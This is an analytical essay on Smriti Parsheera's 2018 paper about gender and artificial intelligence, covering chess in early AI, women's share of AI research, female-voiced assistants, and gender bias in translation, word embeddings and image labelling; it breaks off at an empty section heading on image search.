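# Smriti Parsheera's "A Gendered Perspective on Artificial Intelligence" (2018)

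## The paper, and the choice of chess as a test of intelligence

*A Gendered Perspective on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) is a seven-page policy paper by Smriti Parsheera about how gender affects who does artificial intelligence (AI) research, what they choose to work on, and how the finished products treat women and men. Parsheera, a lawyer, was then a researcher at the National Institute of Public Finance and Policy in New Delhi. MyData's *Smriti Parsheera*, her speaker page for a conference on personal data, gives her field as technology policy, including privacy, digital identity and competition.

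Parsheera presented the paper at ITU Kaleidoscope, the academic conference of the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. The 2018 conference was in Santa Fe, Argentina, from 26 to 28 November, and its theme was "Machine learning for a 5G future". ITU (2018) put the paper first in session 6, on social, legal and ethical aspects of machine learning, and it occupies pages 125 to 131 of the proceedings. Parsheera did no experiment or survey for the paper. She argues from published studies, so the strength of her case depends on how well those studies support the claims she uses them for.

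Parsheera argues that AI systems tend to reflect the knowledge and aims of the people who build them, as well as the strengths and faults of the data that go into them. Most of the builders have been men, and the data carry society's stereotypes about women and men. She concludes that AI can repeat existing biases or make them worse, and she doubts that recruiting more women would be enough to change this. Beyond recruitment, she proposes public standards for fairness, investment in tools that put those standards into practice, and less gendered source data.

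Training data are the text, images or records from which a machine-learning system learns patterns. A system trained on a firm's old personnel files will learn the firm's old habits along with anything useful. Gender bias is a systematic difference in how a system treats or portrays women and men that the task does not justify. A diagnostic program is biased if it misses the same illness more often in women for no medical reason, but not if it reads men's and women's blood tests differently because their normal ranges differ. Knowledge-making is Parsheera's word for how people in a field decide which questions to ask, who works on them and what counts as success. Her chess example is about knowledge-making and has little to do with training data, since the early chess programs followed rules that their programmers wrote.

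### What counts as AI

Parsheera starts with definitions because the field has never agreed on what AI means, so the meaning depends on who is defining it. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, defined AI as the science and engineering of making intelligent machines, and intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson called intelligence the quality that lets an entity function appropriately and with foresight in its environment. Both definitions are broad enough to cover people, animals and machines.

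In their AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig sort definitions of AI by whether they concern a machine's reasoning or its behaviour, and by whether they measure the machine against people or against an ideal of rationality. The Turing test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, measures a machine's behaviour against people's. A machine passes if a questioner cannot tell its answers from a person's. Russell and Norvig find this an odd goal, observing that aeronautical engineers do not try to build machines that pigeons would mistake for pigeons.

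A looser definition matters more to Parsheera's argument. In *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, a report from AI100, Stanford University's long-running study of the field, Stone, Brooks and colleagues (2016) allowed that AI can be defined as what AI researchers do. Parsheera points out that this gives practitioners the power to decide what the discipline includes as well as to set their own agenda. The definition is circular, but it is hard to fault as a description of who decides what counts as AI. The Stanford panel's chapter on the subject, AI100's *Defining AI*, supports that description. The panel thought the lack of an agreed definition had probably helped the field to grow, because practitioners were guided by a rough sense of direction and a drive to make progress. The panel still recommended Nilsson's wording, though, and the looser definition leaves out the limit that funders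 place on researchers' power.

If researchers decide what AI is, a critic who accepts their goal and asks only whether they have reached it will miss something. Parsheera takes this point from Alison Adam, a feminist epistemologist, who studies how gender affects what people accept as knowledge. Adam has in mind critiques like John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment from 1980. In it, someone who knows no Chinese follows rules for matching Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. The replies convince a reader outside that the person understands Chinese, even though the person doesn't. Searle concluded that a computer can behave intelligently without having a mind, because it may lack consciousness and intentionality (the capacity of thoughts to be about something).

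Adam has two objections to critiques of this sort. First, they judge AI against an ideal of intelligence, when how people use it matters more; for her, AI succeeds by spreading through everyday life. Second, they ignore how AI systems reinforce existing power structures, in a field that has failed to represent the knowledge of some social groups, including women. Neither objection refutes Searle, who was asking a different question. Adam asks whose thinking the builders took as their model, and Parsheera uses the example of chess to explore that question.

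### The chess case

The term "artificial intelligence" comes from a funding proposal. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500 to hold a "2 month, 10 man study" at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. Parsheera remarks that there seemed to be no doubt about the gender of the ten. The phrase alone is weak evidence, because English speakers of the period routinely counted staff in men. The organisers' mailing list of people interested in the project is better evidence. It has 47 names, and every first name given in full is a man's.

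Parsheera bases the link to chess on Adam's book *Artificial Knowledge* (1998) and a remark it quotes from the AI researcher Robert Wilensky. According to Wilensky, the founders of AI were interested in intelligence, looked for the smartest people, and decided that they themselves were the smartest. They were mathematicians by training, and mathematicians prove theorems and play chess, so they reasoned that "if it proves a theorem or plays chess, it must be smart".

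Parsheera says that people associate both pursuits mainly with men, and she cites a psychological study by Anne Maass and colleagues on the continuing under-inclusion and underperformance of women in chess. She infers that the researchers' "context", including their gender, set the direction of the field. She writes that one can imagine a group that included some women arriving at an entirely different set of ideas for testing machine intelligence.

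Parsheera attributes the early researchers' choices to their own experiences, interests and social conditioning, not to malice towards women. She also rejects the idea that men and women have separate kinds of knowledge, since each group holds many viewpoints. She treats a gendered perspective as the starting point for a research agenda that should eventually move beyond that division.

The claim that the founders took their own pursuits as the mark of intelligence is well supported, and by better evidence than Wilensky's remark. Wilensky calls the founders "they", and his name is not on the Dartmouth mailing list, so his remark is not a first-hand account. Claude Shannon, the Bell Laboratories mathematician who was one of the four proposers, wrote in his part of the proposal that people who discuss mechanised intelligence often think of "the most advanced human thought activities", and gave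 proving theorems, writing music and playing chess as examples. Wilensky gives two of the same examples. *A Checkered Past* (2019), a master's thesis on the history of game-playing programs, reports that at least seven of the twenty or so people who came to Dartmouth had written a program for chess, draughts or noughts-and-crosses.

### Other reasons for choosing chess

The problem begins with the step from the choice of chess to gender. The men who proposed chess also proposed other approaches. Turing (1950) ended the essay that introduced his test by asking where to begin. He noted that many people favoured a very abstract activity such as chess. Another option was to give a machine the best sense organs that money could buy and teach it to understand and speak English, pointing things out and naming them as one would for a child. He did not know which was right and thought both worth trying.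 Earlier in the essay he had developed the second idea at some length, describing a simple "child" program that would be educated, partly through rewards and punishments that made the machine more or less likely to repeat what it had just done.

The Dartmouth proposal supports the same conclusion. McCarthy and colleagues listed seven problems for the summer, including the use of language, networks of artificial neurons, self-improvement, and randomness as a source of creativity. Chess is not on the list, but it appears in Shannon's individual statement, where he proposed starting with simple environments and working up to such advanced activities in easy stages. To show how little the field's agenda has changed since 1955, Parsheera matches three of the seven problems to their present-day names: natural language processing, machine learning and deep learning. It follows, though she does not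 say so, that an all-male group proposed both the topics that now dominate AI and those that have faded.

Chess also had practical attractions. Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) gives four reasons for starting with it. First, the rules and the goal are sharply defined. Second, the problem is neither trivial nor hopelessly hard. Third, people generally think that skilful play requires thought, so a machine that played well would force them either to admit that machines can think or to narrow what they mean by thinking. Fourth, the separate squares and moves suit a digital computer. Only the third reason concerns chess's standing as an intellectual pursuit. Shannon conceded that the problem perhaps had no practical importance, but he hoped it would open the way to others, such as translation, telephone routing and logical deduction.

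Shannon's method explains much of what followed. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so a move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and a 40-move game about 10<sup>120</sup>. No machine could search them all. Shannon's program would look a few moves ahead and score each position it reached, counting nine points for a queen, five for a rook, three for a bishop or knight and one for a pawn, with small adjustments for factors such as mobility. It would then work backwards, assuming that the opponent always picks the reply that is worst for the program. In his example, the best replies to three candidate moves lead to scores of +1, −7 and −6, so the program plays the first move. This procedure is called minimax because one side maximises the score and the other minimises it.

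In *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (2011), the historian Nathan Ensmenger traces how minimax affected the field. The title refers to a comparison that AI researchers liked to make between chess and the fruit fly on which geneticists built their science. Chess had practical advantages that don't depend on the programmer's gender. Minimax was easy to program and played better on every faster computer. Chess players also already had a rating system, so researchers could measure their progress from year to year, which colleagues working on language could not.

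Ensmenger does not think technical convenience fully explains the choice of chess. Draughts, Nim and Go also have clear rules and goals. Chess also had a standard notation, a large stock of recorded games, a tournament circuit and a reputation as the summit of human intellect. Turing and Shannon were keen amateur players. Employers looked for chess players when they hired programmers, and a 1965 article explicitly advised them to do so. Gender could have mattered through this hiring practice, which is a more concrete route than Parsheera offers. If most chess players were men, recruiters who took that advice would have hired mostly men, who would have brought their regard for chess with them. Ensmenger describes the interest in chess as self-perpetuating, but the extension to gender is an inference that would need hiring records to support it.

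His account is also the best support for Parsheera's broader point that the choice of a test can steer a whole field. He argues that the success of minimax drew researchers away from more general problems and yielded little theory. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by examining 200 million positions a second, which is nothing like the way people play. McCarthy complained that year that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies for racing. How much the focus on chess held the field back is debatable, since *A Checkered Past* credits work on games with early advances in machine learning and search. Some pioneers had doubts from the start. *The Play's the Thing*, a paper for a history of science meeting in July 2026, describes how Turing and his fellow programmer Christopher Strachey came to see winning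 games as a poor sign of intelligence, and hoped instead for machines that could surprise people and make mistakes.

Parsheera states her inference about gender with varying confidence. In the discussion of chess, she writes that the researchers' context, including their gender, "has therefore defined the directions" in which AI progressed, but in the next sentence she claims only that different ideas "may have emerged" from a group that included women. In the conclusion, she writes that the gender of the founders and of later researchers "has played a role in determining the course of AI research", and in her slides for the talk she calls the role "key". Her evidence is the same throughout, and it supports only the claim that different ideas may have emerged.

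It is hard to know what a mixed group would have chosen, because the founders had a good deal in common besides being men. Wilensky's joke, for example, is about mathematicians. The Computer History Museum calls the pioneers' idea of intelligence "masculine-gendered" and Eurocentric because it ranked logic and problem-solving above bodily, emotional and social abilities, but it also traces that ranking to a philosophical tradition that goes back to Aristotle. A woman with a doctorate in mathematics in 1955 would have absorbed much of the same tradition, and might well have picked theorem proving too. Parsheera also notes that women hold many different views, which makes a mixed group's choice even harder to predict. Evidence of what the women who programmed computers in the 1940s and 1950s wanted to do with them might help, but Parsheera cites none.

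## Women's share of AI research, and assistants with female voices

Parsheera thinks the gender imbalance among AI's founders has lasted and keeps women's ideas off the research agenda. One of her examples is the Hall of Fame that the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, set up for the leading contributors to AI. None of its ten members was a woman. But a hall of fame mostly honours long careers, so it is better evidence of who entered the field decades earlier than of who worked in it in 2018.

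Parsheera cites UNESCO Institute for Statistics figures for science in general, which show that women made up less than 29% of researchers worldwide and about 14.3% in India. She also cites a survey of computer science doctorates in India, in which women were 32% of the 2016 graduates. Most of the graduates, men and women together, went into teaching, and only a few joined research laboratories. She infers that the proportion of these women who reached applied research was probably much smaller. This is reasonable as a point about the number of women. But their share of laboratory jobs would fall below 32% only if women chose teaching more often than men did, and she gives no figures on that.

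She also writes that the few women who enter the field report sexual harassment and discrimination in pay and promotion. This adds to the "leaky pipe", the loss of women at each stage of a scientific career. Her source is *Elephant in the Valley* (2015), a survey of more than 200 women, most of them senior, in and around Silicon Valley. Sixty per cent of respondents reported unwanted sexual advances. The survey covered the technology industry as a whole and did not use a random sample, so it is weak evidence about AI laboratories.

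The decline in women's share of science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) between graduation and senior posts is well documented. According to the World Economic Forum's *Gender Parity in the Intelligent Age* (2025), a paper written with LinkedIn, women were 35.5% of STEM graduates in 2017, but only 29.6% of those who started STEM jobs the next year. In 2024 they held 24.4% of managerial posts in STEM and 12.2% of top executive posts. Figures like these show where the share falls, but not how much of the fall is due to discrimination.

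### What the current figures count

Women's share of researchers in science as a whole has hardly changed. It rose from 29.4% in 2012 to 31.1% in 2022, according to UNESCO figures cited in the Society of Women Engineers' *Global STEM Workplace*. Even that small rise needs some caution, because UNESCO builds its world figure from national reports, so the total depends partly on which countries report and when. UNESCO's *The Gender Gap in Science* (2024) notes that 130 countries reported a share between 2012 and 2021. The choice of method makes a bigger difference. The publisher Elsevier, which works from publication records, put women at 41% of researchers in 2022, according to Axios' *Where in the world the women scientists are* (2024).

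The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, has the closest thing to a count of AI researchers. It uses data from Zeki, a firm that identifies people outside China by their AI output, such as papers and new models. The other recent figures, including those in an August 2026 LinkedIn report on hiring, come from LinkedIn profiles. Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom* summarises that report.

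| Who is counted | Where and when | Women's share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers in all fields | World, 2022 | 31.1% | UNESCO, in Society of Women Engineers |
| AI authors and inventors | United States, 2025 | 27.7% | Stanford HAI |
| AI authors and inventors | India, 2025 | 28.0% | Stanford HAI |
| LinkedIn members classed as "AI talent" | United States, 2025 | 34.3% | Stanford HAI |
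| LinkedIn members who list AI engineering skills | 75 economies, 2025 | 29.4% | World Economic Forum |
| New hires into AI roles | United States, 2025 | 26% | LinkedIn, in Axios |

Women make up between a quarter and about a third of the total under each definition. The figures are too different in kind to show a trend, and none continues the series that Parsheera quoted. The figure closest in date to her paper is a 2018 World Economic Forum estimate, cited by ITU, that women were 22% of AI professionals worldwide.

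UNESCO's overall figure probably overstates women's share of AI research. UNESCO's *Status and Trends of Women in Science* (2025) finds that women are moving towards equal numbers with men in universities and the public sector, but that men still dominate private research in most countries. Private firms now build nearly all the leading AI systems. Stanford HAI attributes 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 to industry alone and one to universities alone.

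LinkedIn found that women made up half of US hires into non-AI jobs in 2025, compared with 26% for AI jobs. Seniority matters too, because Parsheera is concerned with who sets the agenda. Axios reports that men took 82% of new jobs as "member of technical staff", a common title for researchers and engineers at AI laboratories, with median listed pay of $223,000. Data annotators, who label examples for models to learn from, were split about evenly between men and women, and their median pay was $51,000. Across 27 countries, women held 27% of AI roles at AI companies and 31% at other companies, according to Carrier Management (2026). The Persistent reports that LinkedIn counted a firm as an AI company if at least a tenth of its jobs were in AI. Women held 13% of executive AI posts at AI companies.

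The supply of graduates explains some of this. Stanford HAI reports that women in the United States earned 27% of bachelor's degrees, 36% of master's degrees and 31% of doctorates in subjects related to AI software in 2024, although they earned nearly 60% of all degrees. An employer who hired from the new doctorates without regard to gender would have a research staff that was just under a third women. Women's 18% share of members of technical staff is well below that, so degrees can't be the whole explanation, though these jobs also draw on older cohorts and people with other training.

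India's Department of Science and Technology put women at 16.6% of the country's researchers in 2018, not far above Parsheera's figure. However, women make up 28.0% of India's AI authors and inventors, about the same share as in the United States. Her general figure for Indian science therefore seems to have been a poor guide to AI. Indian women also score higher than American women on the AI Index's measure of skill penetration, 1.9 against 1.71, according to DT Next's *Women in India top AI-related skills globally, higher than US*. But that measure compares how common AI skills are among people in similar occupations, so a country can score highly even if few of its women work in AI.

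### Is the gap closing?

Stanford HAI states in the overview of its research chapter that there has been no meaningful progress on gender "in any country since 2010". The section on gender has a slightly more cautious claim, that the ratio stayed flat in almost every country. The World Economic Forum seems to contradict both claims. It reports that women's share of people listing AI engineering skills rose from 23.5% in 2018 to 29.4% in 2025, and that the gap narrowed in 74 of 75 economies over five years.

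The two figures differ partly because they cover different people. Zeki's data cover people who have produced AI work that others can see. The World Economic Forum's data cover anyone who adds a skill such as machine learning to a LinkedIn profile. A software tester who takes a course and updates her profile raises the Forum's figure but not Zeki's.

This does not settle the matter, because the AI Index also uses LinkedIn data. In the chapter on the economy, Stanford HAI finds that women's share of "AI talent" has been mostly flat since 2016. So one company's records appear to support both conclusions. LinkedIn may have used a different definition of talent for each publication. The scale of the charts may also matter, because a rise of six percentage points over seven years is hard to see on the 0 to 100% axis that the AI Index uses for its national figures. Some of the disagreement could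 be about whether six points is meaningful.

Whether the gap is narrowing also depends on how it is measured. On LinkedIn, 0.3% of men and 0.1% of women listed AI engineering skills in 2018, compared with 2.0% and 1.1% in 2025. The gap shrank in relative terms, because men went from being about three times as likely as women to list such skills to less than twice as likely. In absolute terms, it grew from 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points. Women may also underreport their skills. When LinkedIn added skills that it inferred from the rest of a profile, women's share rose from 29.8% to 37.7%.

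Both findings can be true. More women are acquiring AI skills, or at least listing them, but their share of the people who publish and invent has barely changed. The second finding matters more for Parsheera's argument, which is about who decides what AI researchers study.

### Why assistants sounded female

Parsheera's second sign of the imbalance is that Apple's Siri, Amazon's Alexa, Google's assistant and Microsoft's Cortana commonly came with female-sounding voices, as did most satellite navigation systems. She suggests that firms may have chosen these voices deliberately for business reasons, because listeners prefer a woman's voice for such machines. Or they may have unknowingly repeated the stereotype that a woman's voice is better suited to roles that demand obedience. For the second explanation she relies on a post on IBM's company blog, which is thin support for a claim about psychology.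 She also partly blames a lack of diversity among the people who design and test AI products.

These explanations overlap. If customers like a female voice because they expect helpers to be women, a firm that follows its customer research will make a sound commercial decision and also reproduce the stereotype. A team with as many women as men could read the same research and choose the same voice, so even if both explanations are right, they don't show that the designers' gender made a difference.

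Apple launched Siri in 2011 with a female voice in the United States and a male voice in the United Kingdom. The same company made both choices, so the make-up of its workforce is unlikely to explain the difference.

UNESCO made the fullest case against the designers in *I'd Blush if I Could* (2019), a report on women and digital skills. The title is Siri's former reply to being called a sexist name. By the time the report came out, Apple had changed the reply to say that Siri did not know how to respond. UNESCO blamed overwhelmingly male engineering teams for assistants that responded flirtatiously to abuse, and worried that obliging female voices would teach people to expect women to be servile. It recommended that companies stop making assistants female by default.

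The scripted reply supports Parsheera's argument better than the voice does. Customer research might lead any team to choose a female voice, but someone had to write that reply, and others had to accept it. A more mixed group of writers and testers would plausibly have objected, but this is a guess, because nobody has published a comparison of the teams that wrote such replies with the teams that didn't.

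Some defaults have changed since then. In 2019 Google began randomly assigning new users in several languages one of two voices, which it named after colours. In 2021 Apple began asking English-speaking users to choose a voice when they set up a device, and added two new voices. In 2022 it added another that was harder to identify as male or female. Amazon added a male-sounding voice for Alexa in 2021 but kept the original as the default. When OpenAI added speech to ChatGPT in 2023, it offered a choice of five voices.

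Women's voices still have commercial appeal. In 2024 the actor Scarlett Johansson said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked her to voice ChatGPT because people would find her voice comforting. OpenAI withdrew one of its five voices after she complained that it sounded like her, but denied having imitated her.

### Do people treat a female-sounding machine differently?

Since the 1990s, researchers have tested whether people apply gender stereotypes to computers with male or female voices. In *Are Machines Gender Neutral?* (1997), Clifford Nass, Youngme Moon and Nancy Green had 40 people work with computers that differed only in whether the voice was male or female. The participants did apply stereotypes. For instance, they took praise from a male-voiced computer more seriously and thought a female-voiced one knew more about love and relationships. The study was small and its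 machines now seem primitive, but later work has found similar effects.

In *Female by Default?* (2021), Suzanne Tolmeijer and colleagues ran an online experiment in which 234 people heard assistants with male, female or ambiguous voices carry out two kinds of task. Listeners again attributed stereotypical traits to the voices, but they did not trust the ambiguous voice significantly less than the others. This weakens the business argument for a female default, at least where the firm's goal is users' trust.

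The preference for female voices may depend on the listener and the situation. In a laboratory study of 40 people, Amama Mahmood and Chien-Ming Huang (2024) had assistants make mistakes and then either apologise or offer compensation. Men preferred the apologetic assistant to have a feminine rather than a masculine voice, which fits the idea that some users like a woman's voice in a deferential role. Men also interrupted the assistant more often than women did, whatever voice it had, which suggests that a new voice alone would not make users more polite.

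The largest of these experiments used labels instead of voices. Sepideh Bazazi, Jurgis Karpus and Taha Yasseri (2025) asked 402 people to play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do well if both cooperate, but each can do better by betraying a partner who cooperates. The researchers told participants that their partner was a human or an AI, and labelled it male, female, non-binary or gender-neutral. Participants exploited AI partners more when they were labelled female and distrusted them more when they were labelled male, much as people do with human partners. The tendency to exploit a female partner was stronger when the partner was supposedly an AI.

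This supports Parsheera's view that giving a machine a gender has consequences, since even a written label changed what people did. None of these four experiments tested UNESCO's greater worry, that habits people form with machines will carry over to women, which would require tracking how people treat others over time.

### Does the gender of developers change what they build?

Parsheera's claim about designers is the hardest part of her case to test, because companies do not assign men and women to products at random. Bo Cowgill, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) came closest in *Biased Programmers? Or Biased Data?* They had about 400 AI engineers each write a program to predict people's math performance. They randomly varied the quality of the training data, the engineers' incentives, and whether engineers received a reminder about bias or technical advice on reducing it. They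 checked 8.2 million predictions against the actual results of about 20,000 people.

Biased data caused most of the bias in the predictions. About a third of the benefit of better data came indirectly, because engineers with good data worked harder and responded more to incentives. The researchers found no evidence that women wrote less biased programs than men. Engineers who showed less bias on a psychological test linking gender with careers did no better.

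This result counts against the claim that a shortage of women among designers leads to biased products, but another result gives the claim some support. Engineers from the same demographic group tended to make similar errors, so averaging the predictions of different groups gave more accurate results. A mixed team might therefore do better because its members make different mistakes, even if no member is less biased than another. However, the experiment did not put people into teams, so we can't tell from it whether they would combine their work that well in an office.

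The engineers also did not choose their own problem, whereas Parsheera's deeper concern is that women's absence affects which problems researchers take up. The best evidence on that comes from medicine. In *Who Do We Invent For?*, Rembrand Koning, Sampsa Samila and John-Paul Ferguson (2021) analysed 441,504 American biomedical patents from 1976 to 2010. All-female teams were 35% more likely than all-male teams to work on women's health. The study is observational, and women who go into biomedical research may differ from those who go into AI. It is also fairly obvious which medical inventions serve women in particular, but this is harder to tell for a better translation program or image classifier.

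Still, the two studies together suggest that Parsheera was right to emphasize research agendas but had less support for blaming stereotyped products on the people who made them. An engineer's gender seems to affect the choice of problem more than the bias in the solution, where the data matter more.

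## Gender bias learned from data: translation, word embeddings and images

Parsheera also blames stereotyped products on their training data, and her first example is translation. Turkish has a single pronoun, *o*, for "he", "she" and "it", and the Finnish *hän* means both "he" and "she". English usually requires a choice, so a system that has to produce one English sentence will use the pronoun that its training data make more likely. In her paper in the *Proceedings of the 2018 ITU Kaleidoscope*, Parsheera writes that services such as Google's generally used "he" for engineers, doctors and soldiers, and "she" for teachers, nurses and secretaries. They also used "he" for happy or hard-working people and "she" for lazy or unhappy ones.

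In her talk, Parsheera illustrated this with sentences that Google Translate had translated into Turkish or Finnish and back into English. "She is smart" became "O akıllı" in Turkish, which came back as "He's smart". "He is lazy" came back as "She's lazy". In Finnish, a male nurse came back as a woman and a female engineer as a man. The translations into Turkish and Finnish are correct, but in translating back, the system adds a gender that the Turkish or Finnish sentence doesn't contain.

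### What has changed in translation

A few chosen sentences can't show how common the problem was, but Google acknowledged it. Eight days after the conference ended, Kuczmarski (2018) announced in *Reducing gender bias in Google Translate* that the website would show both feminine and masculine translations of Turkish sentences such as "o bir doktor". He explained that the system learned from hundreds of millions of translated examples on the web and had inadvertently copied their biases.

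The first method did not extend well to other languages. It produced the masculine and feminine versions separately, and they often differed in more than gender, so Google failed to show both for up to 40% of eligible queries. Johnson (2020), in *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate*, describes the replacement. The system translates the sentence once, checks whether the translation has added a gender, and then rewrites it with the other gender. Google counted any unwarranted choice of gender as bias. By that measure, the new method reduced bias by 95% for Turkish, compared with 60% for the old one, and by at least 90% for Finnish, Hungarian and Persian. But the correction comes after the translation, so the underlying model can remain biased. Google still offers paired translations only for short sentences, and only in some languages.

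An experiment with Turkish film subtitles shows how far this correction works. In *Gender Bias and Contextual Sensitivity in Machine Translation*, Portillo-Palma and Alvarez-Vidal (2024) collected 1,734 sentences about emotions, roughly half about women. They had four systems translate each sentence alone, then with surrounding text that made the person's gender clear.

| System | Avoided choosing a gender when there was no context | Got the gender right when there was context |
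|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 72.2% | 52.5% |
| Gemini | 28.2% | 95.1% |
| DeepL | 23.1% | 91.9% |
| ChatGPT | 3.4% | 98.0% |

Google Translate was the best at indicating that a person's gender was unknown, but when the text specified the gender, it did little better than chance. ChatGPT showed the opposite pattern. Without context, it used "he" for nearly all the angry, proud and frightened people to whom it gave a gender. The scores in the first column are a little harsh, because the researchers counted "they" as an error.

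The larger tests also suggest that translation systems use "he" for most people, a pattern that Parsheera's examples of stereotyping don't show. *Translate With Care* (Zahraei and Emami, 2025) used sentences that mention a man and a woman and then say something about one of them without indicating which. Where a stereotype could affect the choice, Google Translate used "he" 75% of the time and "she" 19%. For GPT-4, a model from 2023, the figures were 60% and 22%. Stereotypes changed the strength of this preference but did not reverse it. Google Translate used "he" 5.9 times as often as "she" in sentences about leadership, and 2.8 times as often in sentences about stereotypically feminine traits.

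Newer models also favour masculine forms. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez, 2026) tested 15 systems, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Google Translate, on translating job titles from Basque, which has no grammatical gender. All 15 favoured masculine forms in Spanish, as did all those that translated into French. Women are 96.5% of housekeepers in the Basque Country, but on average the systems used the masculine form for housekeeper in roughly 85% of the Spanish translations. Nurse was the only job for which several systems consistently used the feminine form even slightly more often than the employment figures would justify.

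Grammar partly explains this, since Spanish and French speakers use the masculine when they don't know or don't want to specify someone's gender. A human translator might also write *el* for an unknown housekeeper, though probably not 85% of the time. Oprea (2025), in *Gender Resolution in Google Translate and ChatGPT*, found a similar masculine default across five target languages. ChatGPT offered alternatives more often than Google Translate, but its first answers were similar. The companies have released stronger models since these tests, and those may do better.

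### How word embeddings pick up gender

Parsheera traces the translation problem to word embeddings, citing *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* by Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016). They studied embeddings and did not test a translation system, but the connection is reasonable because translation systems also represent words as numbers learned from text.

A word embedding is a list of numbers standing for a word. A program learns the numbers from a large body of text, giving similar numbers to words that occur in similar contexts. Each list is a vector, which one can picture as an arrow from the origin of a graph. Two words are similar if their arrows point in nearly the same direction, and the usual measure of this is the cosine of the angle between them:

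cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top of the fraction is the dot product, which is the sum of the matching numbers multiplied together. The bottom is the two arrows' lengths multiplied together. The cosine is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Subtracting the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" gives a rough gender direction, pointing from "he" to "she". In an invented example where each word has only two numbers, if "he" is (−3, 4) and "she" is (3, 4), the gender direction is (6, 0). If "nurse" is (5, 12), its dot product with the gender direction is 5 × 6 + 12 × 0 = 30. The two vectors have lengths 13 and 6, so the cosine is 30/78, or about 0.38. A positive cosine means that the word leans towards "she".

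| Word | Invented vector | Cosine with "she" | Cosine with "he" | Cosine with "she" minus "he" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | (5, 12) | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| engineer | (−7, 24) | 0.60 | 0.94 | −0.28 |
| person | (0, 10) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

All three words are fairly close to both pronouns, as expected of words for people. But "nurse" and "engineer" are each closer to one pronoun than to the other, which is a sign of bias because neither word specifies a gender.

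Bolukbasi and colleagues mainly studied an embedding trained on Google News articles, which represented each word with 300 numbers. They found the gender direction by combining ten word pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", because single pairs are unreliable ("man", for instance, can also be a verb). Across 327 occupations, the average cosine with the gender direction, ignoring the sign, was small at 0.08, but some jobs had much larger values. The researchers also ranked occupations from "she" to "he". The most female were homemaker, nurse and receptionist, and the most male were maestro, skipper and protégé. The ranking had a correlation of 0.51 with American crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each job was.

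In a good word embedding, "man" minus "woman" is close to "king" minus "queen", so arithmetic can solve the puzzle "man is to king as woman is to what?" The same arithmetic matched "computer programmer" with "homemaker", which gave the study its title. The researchers generated 150 analogies for "she" and "he" and showed each to ten crowd workers. At least half the workers judged 29 of the analogies stereotyped, such as nurse and surgeon, and 72 appropriate, such as queen and king. About one in five analogies was therefore stereotyped, which is a lot for a tool that other programs use as a dictionary.

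These associations depend on more than how often two words appear together. Writers tend to mention gender when it is unexpected, so "male nurse" is several times more common than "female nurse". The embedding still puts "nurse" closer to "female" because the program also learns from the other words around "nurse".

Parsheera quotes an example from Bolukbasi and colleagues in which someone searches for a computer science doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University. Two students' web pages are identical except for the names John and Mary. Because the embedding puts computing terms closer to men's names, a search engine that used it would rank John's page higher. Bolukbasi and colleagues call the example hypothetical and did not test a search engine. Parsheera also presents it as something that could happen. The example is a sound argument about a risk, but it isn't evidence that anyone's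 page has dropped in the rankings.

### When a model exaggerates its data

The systems in the examples so far could be repeating the bias in their data without making it worse. Parsheera's evidence that AI can also strengthen a bias comes from *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017). She reports that the training images for cooking contained "33% more females" and that the trained model increased the disparity to 68%. Her text cites the paper as "Zhou et al., 2018", though her reference list has the right name and year.

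Both percentages are gaps between women's share and men's share. In the training images, 33% of the cooks were men and 67% were women, a gap of about 34 percentage points (given as "over 33%" in the study's abstract). In the model's predictions, 16% were men and 84% were women, a gap of 68 points. "33% more females" understates the original imbalance because there were about two women for every man.

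The task Parsheera calls captioning was actually visual semantic role labelling, in which a model fills in a table about a photograph. It names the activity, such as cooking, and then who is doing it, with what tool and where. In a second task, the researchers had a model list the objects in a picture. They used captions there only to find out whether the picture showed a man or a woman.

Guessing can produce this kind of exaggeration. Suppose that a model recognises the cook's gender in half the pictures and can't tell in the rest. If two-thirds of the cooks in its training data were women, its best guess for every unclear picture is "woman". It will then answer "woman" for 67% of the clear pictures and 100% of the unclear ones, or about 84% overall. This matches the study's figure, although the study did not measure how many pictures were unclear.

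Cooking was also an extreme case. Its amplification was 17 percentage points, compared with averages of 5 for activities and 3.6 for objects. Fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification, though it was usually greater where the training data were already skewed toward one gender. The models also made many mistakes. The first got both the activity and the role right only about 24% of the time, so it often had to guess. A more accurate model should need to guess less, so today's systems may not amplify bias by the same amount.

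Zhao and colleagues' correction changes how the trained model chooses its answers, without retraining it. The program labels all the test pictures and compares the proportion of men and women for each activity with the proportion in the training data. If they differ by more than five points, it adjusts the scores against the gender it has predicted too often and labels the pictures again, up to 100 times. This reduced average amplification by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects, with almost no loss of accuracy. For cooking, men's share rose only from 16% to 20%. Even a perfect result would have been 33%, the share in the training data, because the aim was to match that data rather than to make the numbers equal.

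### Image search and faces

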